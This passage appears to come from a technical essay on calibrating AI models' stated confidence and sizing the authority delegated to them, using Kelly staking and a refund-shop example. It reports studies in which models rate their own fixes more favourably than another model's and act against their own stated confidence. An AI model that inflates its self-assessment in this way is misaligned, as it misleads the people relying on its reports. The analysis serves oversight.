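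The size of this bias varied widely. For stated percentages, it was under 2 points in the larger Llama model and 35 points in the larger Qwen model. An easy remedy is to present the model's answer as the user's before asking for a confidence figure, but this may not work for agents. In a small test on 25 tasks, Kaddour and colleagues found that GPT's estimates were 23 points higher for its own fixes than for Gemini's, while Gemini's estimates were 19 points higher for GPT's fixes than for its own. The fixes also differed in quality, so this comparison is harder to interpret than one between identical answers.

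Much of the gap between confidence and accuracy seems to come from the later stages of training, in which developers turn a model that continues text into one that follows instructions. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared their six models before and after that training, using token probabilities to measure confidence. The training made the models more accurate but widened the average gap by 13 points, and the chat format added almost 3 more.

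Tools also change how confident a model is when it is wrong. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) measured a small model's confidence on questions it got wrong with or without tools. The model had 3 billion parameters. On one set of factual questions, its average confidence was 88% without tools, 90% when it could search for information and 95% after it was trained to search. On competition mathematics, where it could run code, its average confidence fell from 97% without tools to 92% with them and 87% after training in their use.

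Xuan and colleagues attribute this to the feedback each tool gives. A search nearly always returns something that looks like support, whereas code can crash or print an absurd number, which signals a mistake. The explanation is plausible, but the model searched only on factual questions and ran code only on mathematics, so the experiment can't show whether the tool or the subject made the difference. Search also raised the model's share of right answers on the factual questions from 16% to 43% after training. The principal therefore gets fewer errors, but the model is more confident in the remaining ones, so they pass a gate more easily. Even with code, the model's average confidence in its wrong answers was well above the shop's 75% threshold.

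In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of inflated confidence inside two models of about the same size. They took cases where a model had confidently given a wrong answer, replaced that answer with the right one, and traced which internal components changed the confidence that followed. A small group of components in the middle and later layers accounted for most of the effect, and largely the same group did so across different sets of questions.

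Those components responded about as strongly to a wrong replacement as to a right one. In one of the models, putting in the right answer lowered an internal measure of confidence by 8.5, and putting in a different wrong answer lowered it by 7.7. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model "is confident in what it said, not in what is true". They had selected cases in which the right answer sharply reduced confidence, so the result doesn't show how often this happens. Weakening the components brought confidence much closer to accuracy. But in all four comparisons they report, a standard statistical correction fitted to checked answers did better than the best adjustment of this kind, and it can be applied without access to the model's interior.

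### When actions contradict stated confidence

Ordinary code can use a model's stated confidence to decide whether an action goes ahead. When the model itself decides when to act, its stated confidence matters only if its behaviour follows it. In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) tested whether it does in seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

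In the first test, the models gave their probabilities for future events and then received $100 to bet at the odds of a prediction market. Each model bet on the side its own probability favoured at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models bet on the other side in most cases. GPT-4o and both Gemini models had bet perfectly on a coin known to be fair, so they could do the arithmetic. Treating the market's odds as evidence would not justify betting on the other side, because moving part of the way towards the market's estimate only justifies a smaller bet.

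The second test gave the models a search tool to use only if they were unsure of a trivia answer. Most models searched somewhat more often when their confidence was low, but for some, confidence and searching were almost unrelated. In the third test, Pal and colleagues told the models their answers were wrong. The models sometimes abandoned answers they had been confident in and defended ones they had doubted. Across all three tests, good calibration hardly predicted consistent behaviour, with an average correlation of 0.17.

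Barkan and colleagues' contracts led them to nearly the opposite conclusion. Each of their models accepted work when its stated chance of success was above a fairly steady threshold, and made poor decisions mainly because the stated chances were too high. Timing may explain the difference. Barkan and colleagues asked for the confidence and the decision in a single reply, so the model had just stated its confidence when it chose. Pal and colleagues asked about trivia confidence and offered the search tool in separate conversations. When they had three open models state their confidence at the end of an answer, the models' reactions to a challenge became more consistent with one measure of confidence but barely more consistent with another.

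A principal who wants to rely on the model's own restraint should therefore at least ask it to state its confidence immediately before it decides. It is safer to have code compare the stated confidence with the threshold, as in Liu and Du's sales assistant.

### Willingness to guess

The most recent figures for leading models are hallucination rates, which people can easily mistake for a measure of calibration. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) tests factual knowledge on more than 40 topics and lets a model decline to answer. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model either got wrong or declined to answer. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis's current leaderboard. The lowest on an earlier version was 17%, for Grok 4.20.

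These rates show how readily a model guesses when it doesn't know, regardless of any probability it attaches to the guess. A model that answered every question and accurately gave its guesses 20% confidence would be perfectly calibrated but have a hallucination rate of 100%. A model can also get a low rate by hardly ever answering. Artificial Analysis listed a tiny model, MiniCPM5-1B, with the lowest rate, 1%, on another earlier version of the leaderboard.

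The hallucination rate also doesn't measure the share of a model's answers that are wrong, which depends on how much the model knows. Suppose one model answers 60% of questions correctly, answers 60% of the rest incorrectly, and abstains on the others. About 29% of its answers are wrong. Another model answers only 5% of questions correctly and 5% of the rest incorrectly, so almost half of its answers are wrong despite its much lower hallucination rate. The rate is useful to a principal who relies on the model to abstain when it doesn't know, but it can't replace checking the accuracy of the model's stated confidence.

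### Why shrinking can't repair a useless score

Lee's figures show that discounting a model's stated confidence can go badly wrong. The shop could do this by calculating the Kelly stake from the stated confidence and multiplying it by a shrinkage factor, a number between 0 and 1 that allows for error. Suppose two models handled refund requests with the same accuracy and average confidence as Claude Fable 5 and DeepSeek V4 had on Lee's task, and each stated its average confidence every time.

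The first model's stated confidence would be 67%, below the shop's threshold of 75%, so the shop would review every request at a cost of 1 unit. Skipping review would cost only 0.24 units per request, because the model is right 94% of the time. No shrinkage factor can correct this, since the stake is already zero. The second model's stated confidence would be 88%, which gives a Kelly stake of 0.52. Even if the shop halved that to 0.26, its budget would shrink by about a fifth per decision, because the model is right only 23% of the time. No shrinkage factor above zero would prevent a loss, since every positive stake loses money when the probability of being right is below break-even.

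Shrinking the stakes can correct their overall size when a model is overconfident but still worth using. Model D states 95% on every refund request and is right on 80% of them, so a factor of one quarter would reduce its stake from 0.80 to the correct 0.20. But the shop would still stake as much on the requests D gets wrong as on those it gets right. With model B, which makes the same number of mistakes, the shop can stake 0.80 on the forty requests at 95% and nothing on the rest. If every decision could take the full Kelly stake, the log growth of the shop's budget per request would be about eight times as high with B as with D.

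For a model like D, the principal should base a single level of authority on its overall success rate and ignore its stated confidence. In Kaddour and colleagues' test, no agent had a success rate above 35%. Given the shop's costs, none of those agents should put a fix into use without review, however confident it is.

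## Correcting stated confidence with checked cases

When a model's stated confidence helps separate its right decisions from its wrong ones, a principal can recalibrate it by checking past decisions and replacing the stated confidence with the success rate estimated from those checks. The shop can estimate how often its model is right when it states 95% confidence without knowing why the model gives that figure.

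### Collecting the cases

The shop gives the model a random sample of real refund requests and records each decision with its stated confidence. Staff then work out which decisions were right. They should do this without seeing the confidence, because a high figure could make a doubtful decision look sound. The shop must use the same prompt that it will use in service, since a change of wording can change the stated confidence. The sample must also include requests the model was sure about, because the shop learns nothing about the 95% if staff check only the requests the model escalates.

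The checked cases should come from the work the model will do. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, tested open models with up to 14 billion parameters on school science questions and on questions that invite common misconceptions. For five of the models, Shen took a confidence threshold meant to keep errors below 20% on the science questions and applied it to the misconception questions. All five models' error rates exceeded 20%, by 1 to 31 percentage points.

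A faulty answer key can do as much harm. In the multiple-choice version of the misconceptions test that Shen started with, the right answer always came first, so a program that always picked the first option would have scored 100%. It would have scored about 25% after Shen shuffled the options. A shop would make a similar mistake if it assumed that every decision nobody complained about was right, because a fraudster who gets the money has no reason to complain.

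### The refund example

Suppose staff check 40 requests on which the model stated about 95% confidence and find that it decided 34 correctly, or 85%. A model that is right 95% of the time would make six or more mistakes in 40 requests only about 1.4% of the time, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation.

Forty cases still leave the true rate uncertain, and the shop may know something from before. Suppose its previous model was right on 75% of the requests where it stated high confidence. The shop decides to give this prior knowledge the weight of ten checked cases, 7.5 right and 2.5 wrong. A Beta distribution describes belief about an unknown proportion, and its two parameters work as counts of successes and failures. Adding the new cases to the old gives

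Beta(7.5 + 34, 2.5 + 6) = Beta(41.5, 8.5).

The posterior mean, which is the average value of the unknown success rate after combining prior knowledge with data, is 41.5/50, or 0.83. The standard deviation is √(0.83 × 0.17 / 51), or about 0.053, which measures the calibration uncertainty that remains after the correction. On these assumptions, there is a 95% chance that the true rate lies between 72% and 92%, and about a 7.5% chance that it is below the shop's break-even probability of 75%.

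The next table shows what each estimate would mean for the faulty kettles, assuming the model reads the warranty as reliably as it decides ordinary requests.

| Estimate | Chance of being right | Kelly fraction | Claims settled before a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 95% | 0.80 | 106 |
| Raw success rate | 85% | 0.40 | 53 |
| Posterior mean | 83% | 0.32 | 42 |

The correction lowers the probability by 12 points but the stake by 60%, because the stake depends on how far the probability is above break-even, and that distance shrinks from 20 points to 8. If the break-even probability were 50%, the same correction would lower the stake only from 0.90 to 0.66. On the large refunds, where the threshold is 97.5%, the model would have no authority before or after the correction.

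In general, each point of error in the probability moves the stake by 1/(1 − break-even probability) points. That is 2 points at a break-even of 50%, 4 points at 75% and 40 points at 97.5%. A shop therefore needs a much more accurate estimate of the success rate to hand over decisions where mistakes are expensive than to hand over decisions where they are cheap.

### Where the prior should come from

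The posterior mean is an average of the observed rate and the prior rate, each weighted by its number of cases. The table shows how other priors change the shop's estimate, first with 34 right decisions out of 40 and then with 340 out of 400.

| Prior | Estimate after 40 cases | Kelly fraction | Estimate after 400 cases | Kelly fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75%, worth 10 cases | 83% | 0.32 | 85% | 0.39 |
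| 50%, worth 10 cases | 78% | 0.12 | 84% | 0.37 |
| 95%, worth 10 cases | 87% | 0.48 | 85% | 0.41 |
| 95%, worth 100 cases | 92% | 0.69 | 87% | 0.48 |

A weak but wrong prior affects the estimate with 40 checked cases and hardly at all with 400. A strong wrong prior keeps distorting the estimate even as the shop checks more cases. The last row shows the result if the shop gives the model's stated 95% more weight than the checks, which is a poor idea because the 95% is the figure in doubt.

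Better sources for the prior are the model's overall success rate, an earlier version's results, or the model's record on similar tasks. If the model's stated confidence helps separate successes from failures at all, its overall success rate will be too low an estimate for the requests it is most confident about. An earlier version may have stated its confidence differently. The prior's weight should reflect how far off its source could be. A prior equivalent to ten cases with a 75% success rate has a standard deviation of 13 percentage points, so it suits a team that would not be surprised if the new model's success rate were 13 points higher or lower than the old one's.

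A correction fitted on one model or task can make confidence much less accurate on another. Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, fitted corrections to token probabilities on one set of mathematics questions, or for one model, and applied them to other questions or another model. For a Llama model, a correction fitted on easy questions reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy on hard ones, but a correction fitted on the hard questions raised the gap on the easy ones by about 20 points. A correction fitted to a Qwen model raised Llama's gap on the same easy questions by at least 46 points.

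Shen found that correcting for the task helped little unless the correction was also specific to the model. The average gap was 16 points with a single correction for all models and tasks, still 16 with one for each task, and 7 with one for each combination of model and task. It is therefore safer for a shop to treat results from elsewhere as a prior that counts for only a few cases, and that its own checks will soon outweigh, than to adopt the whole correction.

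In the shop's case, the prior equals the break-even probability, so the stake based on the posterior mean is the raw-rate stake multiplied by the share of the evidence that comes from new cases, or 0.40 × 40/50 = 0.32. This follows from Morse's result that averaging a probability with the break-even probability has the same effect as fractional Kelly. For this prior, the number of checked cases determines the shrinkage factor, which starts near zero with the first cases and approaches 1 as they accumulate.

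### Bins and curves

The model will also state confidence levels of 80%, 90% and 99%, and the shop may have only a few checked cases at some of them. The shop can estimate the success rate at each level separately or fit one curve to all the cases.

Binning (often called histogram binning) groups similar confidence figures and replaces each one with its group's success rate. It assumes only that cases in a group have roughly the same chance of being right. It doesn't use data from neighbouring groups, so a group with few cases gets a poor estimate.

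Temperature scaling uses a single number, *T*. It turns the confidence *c* into log odds, divides by *T* and turns the result back into a probability:

corrected log odds = log(*c* / (1 − *c*)) / *T*.

A confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1. With *T* = 2, temperature scaling takes the square root of the odds, which gives 4.4 to 1, or 81%. The method assumes that the model's confidence is too far from 50%, or too close to it, by the same factor everywhere. It cannot move a figure from one side of 50% to the other.

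Platt scaling multiplies the log odds by a slope and then adds a constant, so it can also shift every figure down. It assumes that the true success rate follows an S-shaped curve. Model C from the first table needs both the slope and the constant, because the correction has to lower its two confidence figures and also spread them apart. Platt scaling can match both of its success rates, which no single temperature can do.

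Isotonic regression fits the best series of steps that never goes down. *Pinocchio* (2026) notes that the method assumes no particular shape for the curve, so it can correct errors that Platt scaling can't. It still assumes that higher stated confidence never means a lower chance of being right.

Zhao and colleagues fitted all four methods to half of their checked answers and measured the average gap, in percentage points, on the other half.

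| Model and questions | No correction | Temperature | Platt | Isotonic | Binning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, factual questions (PopQA) | 57 | 30 | 1 | 8 | 15 |
| Qwen, factual questions (NQOpen) | 56 | 30 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Llama, multiple-choice exam (MMLU) | 18 | 2 | 3 | 8 | 23 |

Temperature scaling left a 30-point gap on both sets of factual questions, and binning increased the gap on the exam questions. Shen explains that if a model always states more than 50% confidence, temperature scaling can't bring it below 50%. If the model is right less than half the time, the remaining gap must then exceed the distance between its accuracy and 50%. In 8 of Shen's 22 combinations of model and task, the gap after temperature scaling was within a point of that minimum. On the science questions, temperature scaling reduced the smallest Gemma model's gap from 69 points to 26, and Platt scaling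 reduced it to 3, but the model's confidence was still almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones.

The evidence on isotonic regression is mixed. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that it reduced the calibration gap for stated confidence in 19 of 21 model-dataset combinations, and the gap was already below 2 points in the other two. Ma and colleagues found that it often worked with as few as 50 checked cases. But *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) warns that isotonic regression and binning tend to overfit small samples. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) compared the same four methods on confidence expressed in ordinary language and found Platt scaling the most consistent.

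Isotonic regression can also merge confidence levels that the shop wants to keep separate, and the shop then can't set different stakes for them. In Shen's tests, it reduced an average of 20 distinct levels to 5, and in the worst cases to one.

With a few dozen to a few hundred checked cases, Platt scaling seems the better default for a model that uses many confidence levels. It estimates only two numbers, so cases at 90% help to correct the figure at 95%. The shop should still compare the curve with the raw success rate near its threshold, because an S-shaped curve can be wrong there. With thousands of cases, isotonic regression is less prone to overfitting, and it doesn't assume an S-shaped curve. If nearly all the stated figures are 95%, the shop can use the Beta calculation without fitting a curve.

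A method needs more than the stated confidence to sort the cases better. *Pinocchio* includes a comparison method that fits the same kind of regression to both the stated confidence and the length of the answer. A second input such as answer length can change the order of the cases.

Some scores need no correction. Liu and Du fitted temperatures for their sales assistant on a separate set of simulated episodes. After the correction, the gap rose from 1.6 points to 1.8 for decisions about whether to commit to a quote, and fell from 3.2 points to 1.6 for decisions about whether to involve a manager.

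All four methods normally produce a plug-in estimate, a figure the user treats as the true rate. A corrected confidence of 83% looks the same whether it is based on 40 cases or 4,000. The shop should record how many cases support each figure, so it can decide whether to cut the stake further to allow for the remaining uncertainty.

### Measuring the error that remains

After correcting the model's confidence, the shop will want to know how much error is left. The usual measure is expected calibration error, the average gap in the comparisons above. But nobody observes the true success rate at each stated value. If a model's scores vary continuously, each exact value appears once, with one outcome, right or wrong.

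*Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a perfectly calibrated forecaster whose probabilities are spread evenly between one third and two thirds. Comparing each probability with its own outcome would give an average gap of about 48 points, no matter how many forecasts one collects, even though the true gap is zero.

Grouping the scores into bins avoids this, but the answer then depends on the choice of bins, and opposite errors within a bin can cancel out. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, state that for the squared form of the error, every method has some pattern of outcomes for which its average estimate is wrong by an amount that doesn't shrink with more data. An analyst can avoid this only by assuming something about the pattern, such as that the success rate doesn't jump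 up and down between neighbouring scores.

This problem affects stated confidence less than token probabilities, because models mostly repeat the same round numbers. Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, show that the error can be estimated reliably when the scores take only a limited number of values. Small groups can still mislead, because even if a model is right exactly 85% of the time when it says 85%, its accuracy in a sample of ten such cases will differ from 85% by about 9 points on average, just by chance.

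Another proposed measure, distance from calibration, is how far the scores are from those of the nearest perfectly calibrated model. It is easy to estimate, but it can be small even when errors in the scores ruin decisions. Rossellini and colleagues give an example that fits the shop's 75% threshold. Suppose a model is right on 75 of 100 requests and states 74% confidence on each of those and 76% on each of the 25 it gets wrong. Changing every figure to 75% would make it perfectly calibrated, so its distance from calibration is at most 1 point. But the gate lets through the 25 wrong decisions and sends the 75 right ones to staff. This costs the shop 175 units, whereas reviewing everything would have cost 100.

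Rossellini and colleagues propose cutoff calibration error instead. For every range of confidence, this measure compares the total stated confidence of the checked cases in that range with the number the model got right. The error is the largest difference, divided by the total number of checked cases. For model C, the widest range gives the largest difference. The model's stated confidence implies 96.6 right decisions in 100 and it makes 80, so its cutoff calibration error is 0.166. In the example with 74% and 76%, the error is 0.195, so this measure does detect the problem.

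A small cutoff calibration error guarantees reasonably good yes-or-no decisions. Rossellini and colleagues prove that if a principal acts whenever confidence passes the break-even probability, the expected loss exceeds that of the best monotone rule by at most twice the cutoff calibration error. A monotone rule never acts at one level of confidence while escalating at a higher one. The bound assumes that the losses from the two possible mistakes add up to 1. The shop's two losses, 3 units and 1 unit, add up to 4, so its bound is four times as large, or 8 × 0.166 = 1.33 units per request for model C. The actual excess is only 0.12 units, since the gate lets everything through at an expected loss of 0.80 per request, and acting only on the 99% cases would reduce that to 0.68.

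Proving that the error is small takes a lot of data. Under Rossellini and colleagues' general bound, the estimated error is within about 22/√*n* of the true value with 95% confidence, where *n* is the number of checked cases. Guaranteeing an accuracy of 0.05 therefore takes about 200,000 cases. The estimate will usually be much closer than that, because the bound has to hold for every possible pattern of outcomes. Rossellini and colleagues also prove that isotonic regression drives the cutoff calibration error towards zero as the data grow, and they construct a case in which Platt scaling leaves an error even with unlimited data.

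Bairaktari and colleagues object that restricting the comparison to monotone rules is arbitrary, since a model may be miscalibrated in ways that such rules can't exploit. Rossellini and colleagues had defended the restriction by arguing that nobody would carry an umbrella only when the chance of rain is between 20% and 50%. That defence seems right for a gate, but it is weaker for a sliding scale, where the shop chooses among many stakes and an error in the middle of the scale can make one of them too large.

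To cover such cases, Bairaktari and colleagues introduce soft-binned calibration decision loss. This measure randomly rounds each probability up or down to a grid of values, with the grid's spacing set to balance rounding error against calibration error. If the user bases the decision on the rounded probability, the loss from trusting it is at most four times the measure, for any decision whose payoff runs from 0 to 1. Logarithmic growth doesn't meet this payoff condition if the model can stake the whole budget, because the loss then has no limit. If the shop caps the stake, the payoff can be rescaled to meet the condition.

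| Measure | Decisions covered by a guarantee | How the estimation error falls with *n* cases |
|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error | All bounded decisions | Need not fall |
| The same, with suitable bins | All, if the user acts on binned figures | As 1/*n*^(1/3) |
| Distance from calibration | None | As 1/√*n* |
| Cutoff calibration error | Monotone yes-or-no rules | As 1/√*n* |
| Soft-binned decision loss | All bounded decisions, if the user acts on rounded figures | Nearly as fast as 1/√*n* |

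Chatterjee and Barber instead look for a better proxy for the squared expected calibration error. Their measure, rankECE, sorts the cases by confidence, subtracts confidence from outcome for each, and averages the products of neighbouring differences. The average is about zero for a calibrated model and positive if neighbouring differences tend to have the same sign. The measure needs no bins, and its expected value never exceeds the true squared error. It can fall well below that error only if the success rate changes sharply between neighbouring scores.

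The shop should use cutoff calibration error for its gate and the soft-binned measure if it runs a sliding scale with a cap. It should also look at the number of cases and right decisions at each confidence level, because a single average can hide the results at the one level where most of the money is at stake.

### How many cases a high threshold needs

The textbook error bar for a success rate is the rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) show in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that it is too narrow for small samples. In their simulations with 100 cases, intervals meant to contain the true rate 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time, and less often with smaller samples. They recommend using a Beta distribution or the Wilson interval, a standard formula that is more accurate with few cases.

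The choice of interval matters for the shop's 34 right decisions out of 40. The textbook interval runs from 74% to 96%, so the model's stated 95% would look plausible, but the Wilson interval runs from 71% to 93% and excludes it. If all 40 decisions had been right, the textbook interval would have shrunk to exactly 100%, wrongly implying certainty that the model never errs.

If *n* checked cases contain no failures, the upper limit of the failure rate at 95% confidence is about 3/*n*. This is because the chance of *n* clean cases in a row is (1 − *q*)^*n* for a failure rate of *q*, and that chance equals 5% when *q* ≈ 3/*n*. After 40 clean cases, the shop can rule out a failure rate above about 7.5%, but not one of 5%. The table gives the number of clean cases needed to support several success rates.

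| Success rate to establish | Clean cases needed |
|---|---|
| 75% | 11 |
| 95% | 59 |
| 97.5% | 119 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |
| 99.99% | about 30,000 |

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same calculation to safety tests, in which testers try to make a model produce something harmful. When harms are rare, a clean record provides surprisingly little evidence about the harm rate. Suppose the rate is either 0.1% or 0.05%, and an analyst thinks the two are equally likely. After 520 clean tests, the analyst should still give the higher rate a 43% chance.

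Good models will often fail a test that allows no mistakes. A model that is right 99% of the time exceeds the 97.5% that the shop needs for large refunds, but it has a 30% chance of getting through 119 cases without an error. The shop can allow a few failures if it checks more cases. *CORE-RL* (2026) gives how many cases are needed to show a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence: 45 with no failures, 77 with one and 105 with two.

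Choosing the threshold from the same data also increases the number of checked cases needed. If the shop tries 20 thresholds and keeps the one that looks best, it has had 20 chances to get a lucky result. Shen allows for this by dividing the permitted 5% risk of wrongly approving a threshold among all the candidates, which for 20 candidates turns 3/*n* into about 6/*n*. With 200 checked cases, this method approved a threshold for only 3 of the 22 combinations when the permitted error rate was 20%, and for none at 10%. The largest Qwen model got only 8% of the science questions wrong, but 200 cases weren't enough to show that its error rate would stay below 10%.

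All these figures assume that the cases are independent and come from the same mix as future work. If a hundred kettle claims all depend on one reading of the warranty, the shop learns little more from checking them all than from checking one. To learn how reliably the model reads warranties, the shop needs to check its readings of many different clauses.

Checking cases one by one is impractical for very rare failures. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that showing a failure rate of one in a billion would take three billion clean runs. It proposes proving by logical analysis that a program can't fail on most inputs, and sampling only from the rest. If a proof covers 99% of cases, establishing an overall failure rate of one in 10,000 takes about 300 clean cases from the remaining 1%, instead of 30,000 from the whole. The shop can't prove that a language model judges fraud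 correctly, but it can use ordinary code to check that a refund never exceeds the price paid, and save its limited staff checks for decisions that depend on judgement.

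## How much more to shrink when the correction is uncertain

In the shop's 40 checked cases, the model was right on 85% of the requests where it stated 95% confidence, which gives a Kelly stake of 0.40. Combining those cases with the previous model's record gives a posterior mean of 83% and a stake of 0.32. Either percentage could be several points off. Whether the shop should cut its stake again to allow for that depends on which percentage it starts from, and writers on betting disagree about why.

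### Why estimates that are right on average lead to over-staking

The Kelly formula needs the true probability of winning, but a gambler has only an estimate. Baker and McHale (2013), in *Optimal Betting Under Parameter Uncertainty*, showed that a gambler who puts an estimate into the formula should multiply the resulting stake by a shrinkage factor *k* below 1. Their argument assumes the estimate is unbiased, meaning that it may be too high or too low in any one sample but averages out to the true probability over all the samples the gambler might have drawn.

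Suppose an even-money bet wins 70% of the time, so the Kelly formula gives a stake of 0.40 of the gambler's bankroll. The gambler's research is equally likely to suggest 50% or 90%. Those estimates average 70%, but the gambler stakes nothing after the first and 0.80 after the second. At a stake of 0.80, the gambler loses money over time, with average log growth of −0.071 per bet. Staking half of what the formula gives reduces the second stake to 0.40 and raises growth to +0.082.

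*Underbetting the Market* (Grant and Johnstone, 2025) simulates a smaller error. An investor can bet on a coin that returns twice her stake if it lands heads, and she earns 5% interest per round on any money she doesn't bet. She believes the chance of heads is 60%, so the full Kelly stake is 15.8% of her wealth. If she is right, her wealth grows by 6.2% a round at that stake and by 5.6% if she bets only 30% of that amount. If the true chance is 52.5%, growth falls to 3.8% at the full stake and 4.9% at the smaller one. The coin then pays no more on average than the interest, so her best choice would have been to bet nothing and earn 5%, only slightly more than she earns with the smaller stake.

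For small stakes, the best *k* follows from Thorp's approximation to the growth curve. Let *F* be the true Kelly fraction. Growth at a stake *f* is then proportional to 2*Ff* − *f*². The gambler stakes *k* times an estimated fraction that averages *F* and has variance *v*. The square of the estimated fraction averages *F*² + *v*, so average growth is proportional to

2*kF*² − *k*²(*F*² + *v*).

This is largest when *k* = *F*²/(*F*² + *v*). Kelly fractions are proportional to the distance between the probability and the break-even point, so the same ratio holds for probabilities:

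*k* = edge² / (edge² + error variance).

The edge is the true probability minus the break-even probability, and the error variance is the square of the estimate's standard error. *Never Go Full Kelly*, an essay by the LessWrong forum user SimonM, gives the same rule as 1 − 1/(1 + *SR*²), where *SR* is the edge divided by the standard error.

At even odds and a true probability of 0.7, the edge is 0.2. An error of 0.2 gives *k* = 0.04/0.08, or one half, and an error of 0.05 gives 0.94. Morse recalculated the average growth for this case without the small-stake approximation and got similar results. About half Kelly was best for the larger error, and nearly full Kelly was best for the smaller one.

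The next table applies the formula to the shop, whose break-even probability is 75%. It uses the raw success rate to estimate both the edge and the error.

| Cases checked | *k* at a raw rate of 80% | *k* at 85% | *k* at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.24 | 0.61 | 0.94 |
| 40 | 0.38 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| 100 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| 200 | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.99 |

With the same 40 cases, the shop should keep almost the whole stake at a raw rate of 95% and just over a third at 80%. A fixed rule such as half Kelly would cut the stake far too much at 95% and too little at 80%. The figures in the top row are less reliable because a lucky sample inflates the estimated edge, which raises *k* when it should be low.

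### A principal can't bet against its model

Baker and McHale proved that the full stake is never the best one, without assuming any particular distribution of errors. Morse notes that this result depends on the gambler being able to bet on either side, including against the event when an estimate falls below the break-even point. The shop can stop using the model, but it can't make money from the model's mistakes by betting against it.

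A short calculation shows that the shop should still shrink its stake. Call the estimate *q*, the true probability *p* and the break-even probability *c*. At the full stake, the slope of average growth with respect to *k* is the average of *h*(*q*)(*p* − *q*), where

*h*(*q*) = (1 − *c*)/(1 − *q*) − *c*/*q*.

Since *q* averages *p*, this slope equals minus the covariance of *h*(*q*) and *q*. The function *h* rises with *q*, so the covariance is positive and the slope is negative. A slightly smaller stake therefore gives more growth. If the principal can only stake on the model or stay out, *h* is zero below break-even, but it still never falls as *q* rises, so the slope is negative as long as the estimate can take different values above break-even.

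In the even-money example with an error of 0.2, the best factor rises from 0.50 to about 0.56 for someone who can bet on only one side, if the errors follow a bell curve. Shrinking protects a two-sided gambler from sometimes betting heavily on the wrong side. A one-sided gambler needs less of that protection because they stay out when the estimate favors the side they can't bet on. The difference is negligible for the shop. If the model's true success rate is 85% and the shop checks 40 cases, an exact calculation gives a best factor of about 0.72 whether or not the shop can bet against the model.

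The exact calculation also shows a danger that the approximation misses. A model with a true success rate of 85% gets all 40 cases right in about one sample out of 670. The raw success rate is then 100%, so under the Kelly formula the shop stakes its whole budget, and a single failure empties it. Because the logarithm of an empty budget is minus infinity, that one sample makes the average growth of the full plug-in rule minus infinity.

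Investors have more ways than the shop to protect themselves from estimation error. Lillo, Mazzarisi and Tsaknaki (2025), in *Tackling estimation risk in Kelly investing using options*, call the losses from such error "still an open issue". They prove that, in a simple market, an investor can combine two Kelly portfolios, one of which includes a stock option, into a mix that is robust to these errors in the long run. The shop can't buy options on its refund model's accuracy, so it has to protect itself through the size of its stake.

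### Results from real bets

Baker and McHale found that their shrunken stakes did better than ordinary Kelly stakes, both in simulations and on tennis betting data.

In *Kelly betting on horse races with uncertainty in probability estimates*, Metel (2017) got a less clear-cut result from 6,000 races at Tokyo Racecourse between 2002 and 2016. He estimated each horse's chance of winning from its starting position, age, past wins, betting odds and other facts. Each betting rule started with 500 and went through 1,200 races, and Metel averaged the results over five separate sets of races.

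| Betting rule | Final wealth | Races bet on |
|---|---|---|
| Full Kelly on the estimated probabilities | 1,039 | 493 |
| Full Kelly on probabilities averaged over the estimation error | 1,044 | 502 |
| Half Kelly | 743 | 493 |
| Robust rule, strictest setting | 1,244 | 250 |

The robust rule chooses bets to maximize the growth they should reach with 99% probability, given the uncertainty in the estimates. It skipped about half the races that full Kelly bet on and staked more on each of the rest. Half Kelly did worst. Averaging over the estimation error changed little, because it moved the typical probability by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

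Metel's five runs all come from one racecourse, and he gives no range for the results, so luck may explain part of the ranking. But the pattern fits the shrinkage formula. Estimation error matters most where the edge is small, and a rule that drops those bets can do better than one that halves every bet. The shop's equivalent would be to give the model no authority on kinds of request where its measured edge is small compared with the error, and most of the Kelly stake where the edge is large.

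### Demski's objection

Abram Demski, who works on decision theory, objected to SimonM's argument in the comments on the essay. He imagined a gambler who values money logarithmically and whose best estimate of the probability, given everything he knows, is *p*. The Kelly stake at *p* then gives the gambler the highest expected value. Demski could not see why uncertainty about *p* would change that, since *p* already accounts for it.

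The mathematics supports him. For a fixed stake, log growth in Kelly's formula is a straight line in *p*, so if the gambler is unsure of *p*, the average log growth equals the log growth at the average *p*. Suppose the shop thinks its model's true success rate is equally likely to be 73% or 93%. At a stake of 0.32, log growth is −0.030 per decision in the first case and +0.067 in the second. The average is +0.019, the same as if the shop knew the rate was 83%. This equality holds for every other stake too, so 0.32 is the best stake whether or not the shop is certain of the 83%.

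Published work on Bayesian betting contains the same result. Browne and Whitt (1996), in *Portfolio choice and the Bayesian Kelly criterion*, treat the unknown success rate as a random quantity and find that the best policy for a gambler with logarithmic utility is a Kelly bet at the current posterior mean. Chu, Wu and Swartz (2018), in *Modified Kelly criteria*, choose the stake that minimises the average growth lost by not knowing the true rate, which is also the Kelly bet at the posterior mean.

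*Modified Kelly Fraction*, a poster by Chu and colleagues, gives the example of a sports bettor who has won 100 of 180 bets, each of which returns 1.909 times the stake when it wins. The raw win rate of 55.6% gives a Kelly stake of 6.7% of the bettor's money. Chu and colleagues use a prior centred on 50% and worth 100 bets, which lowers the estimated win rate to 53.6%. That change alone reduces the stake to 2.5%.

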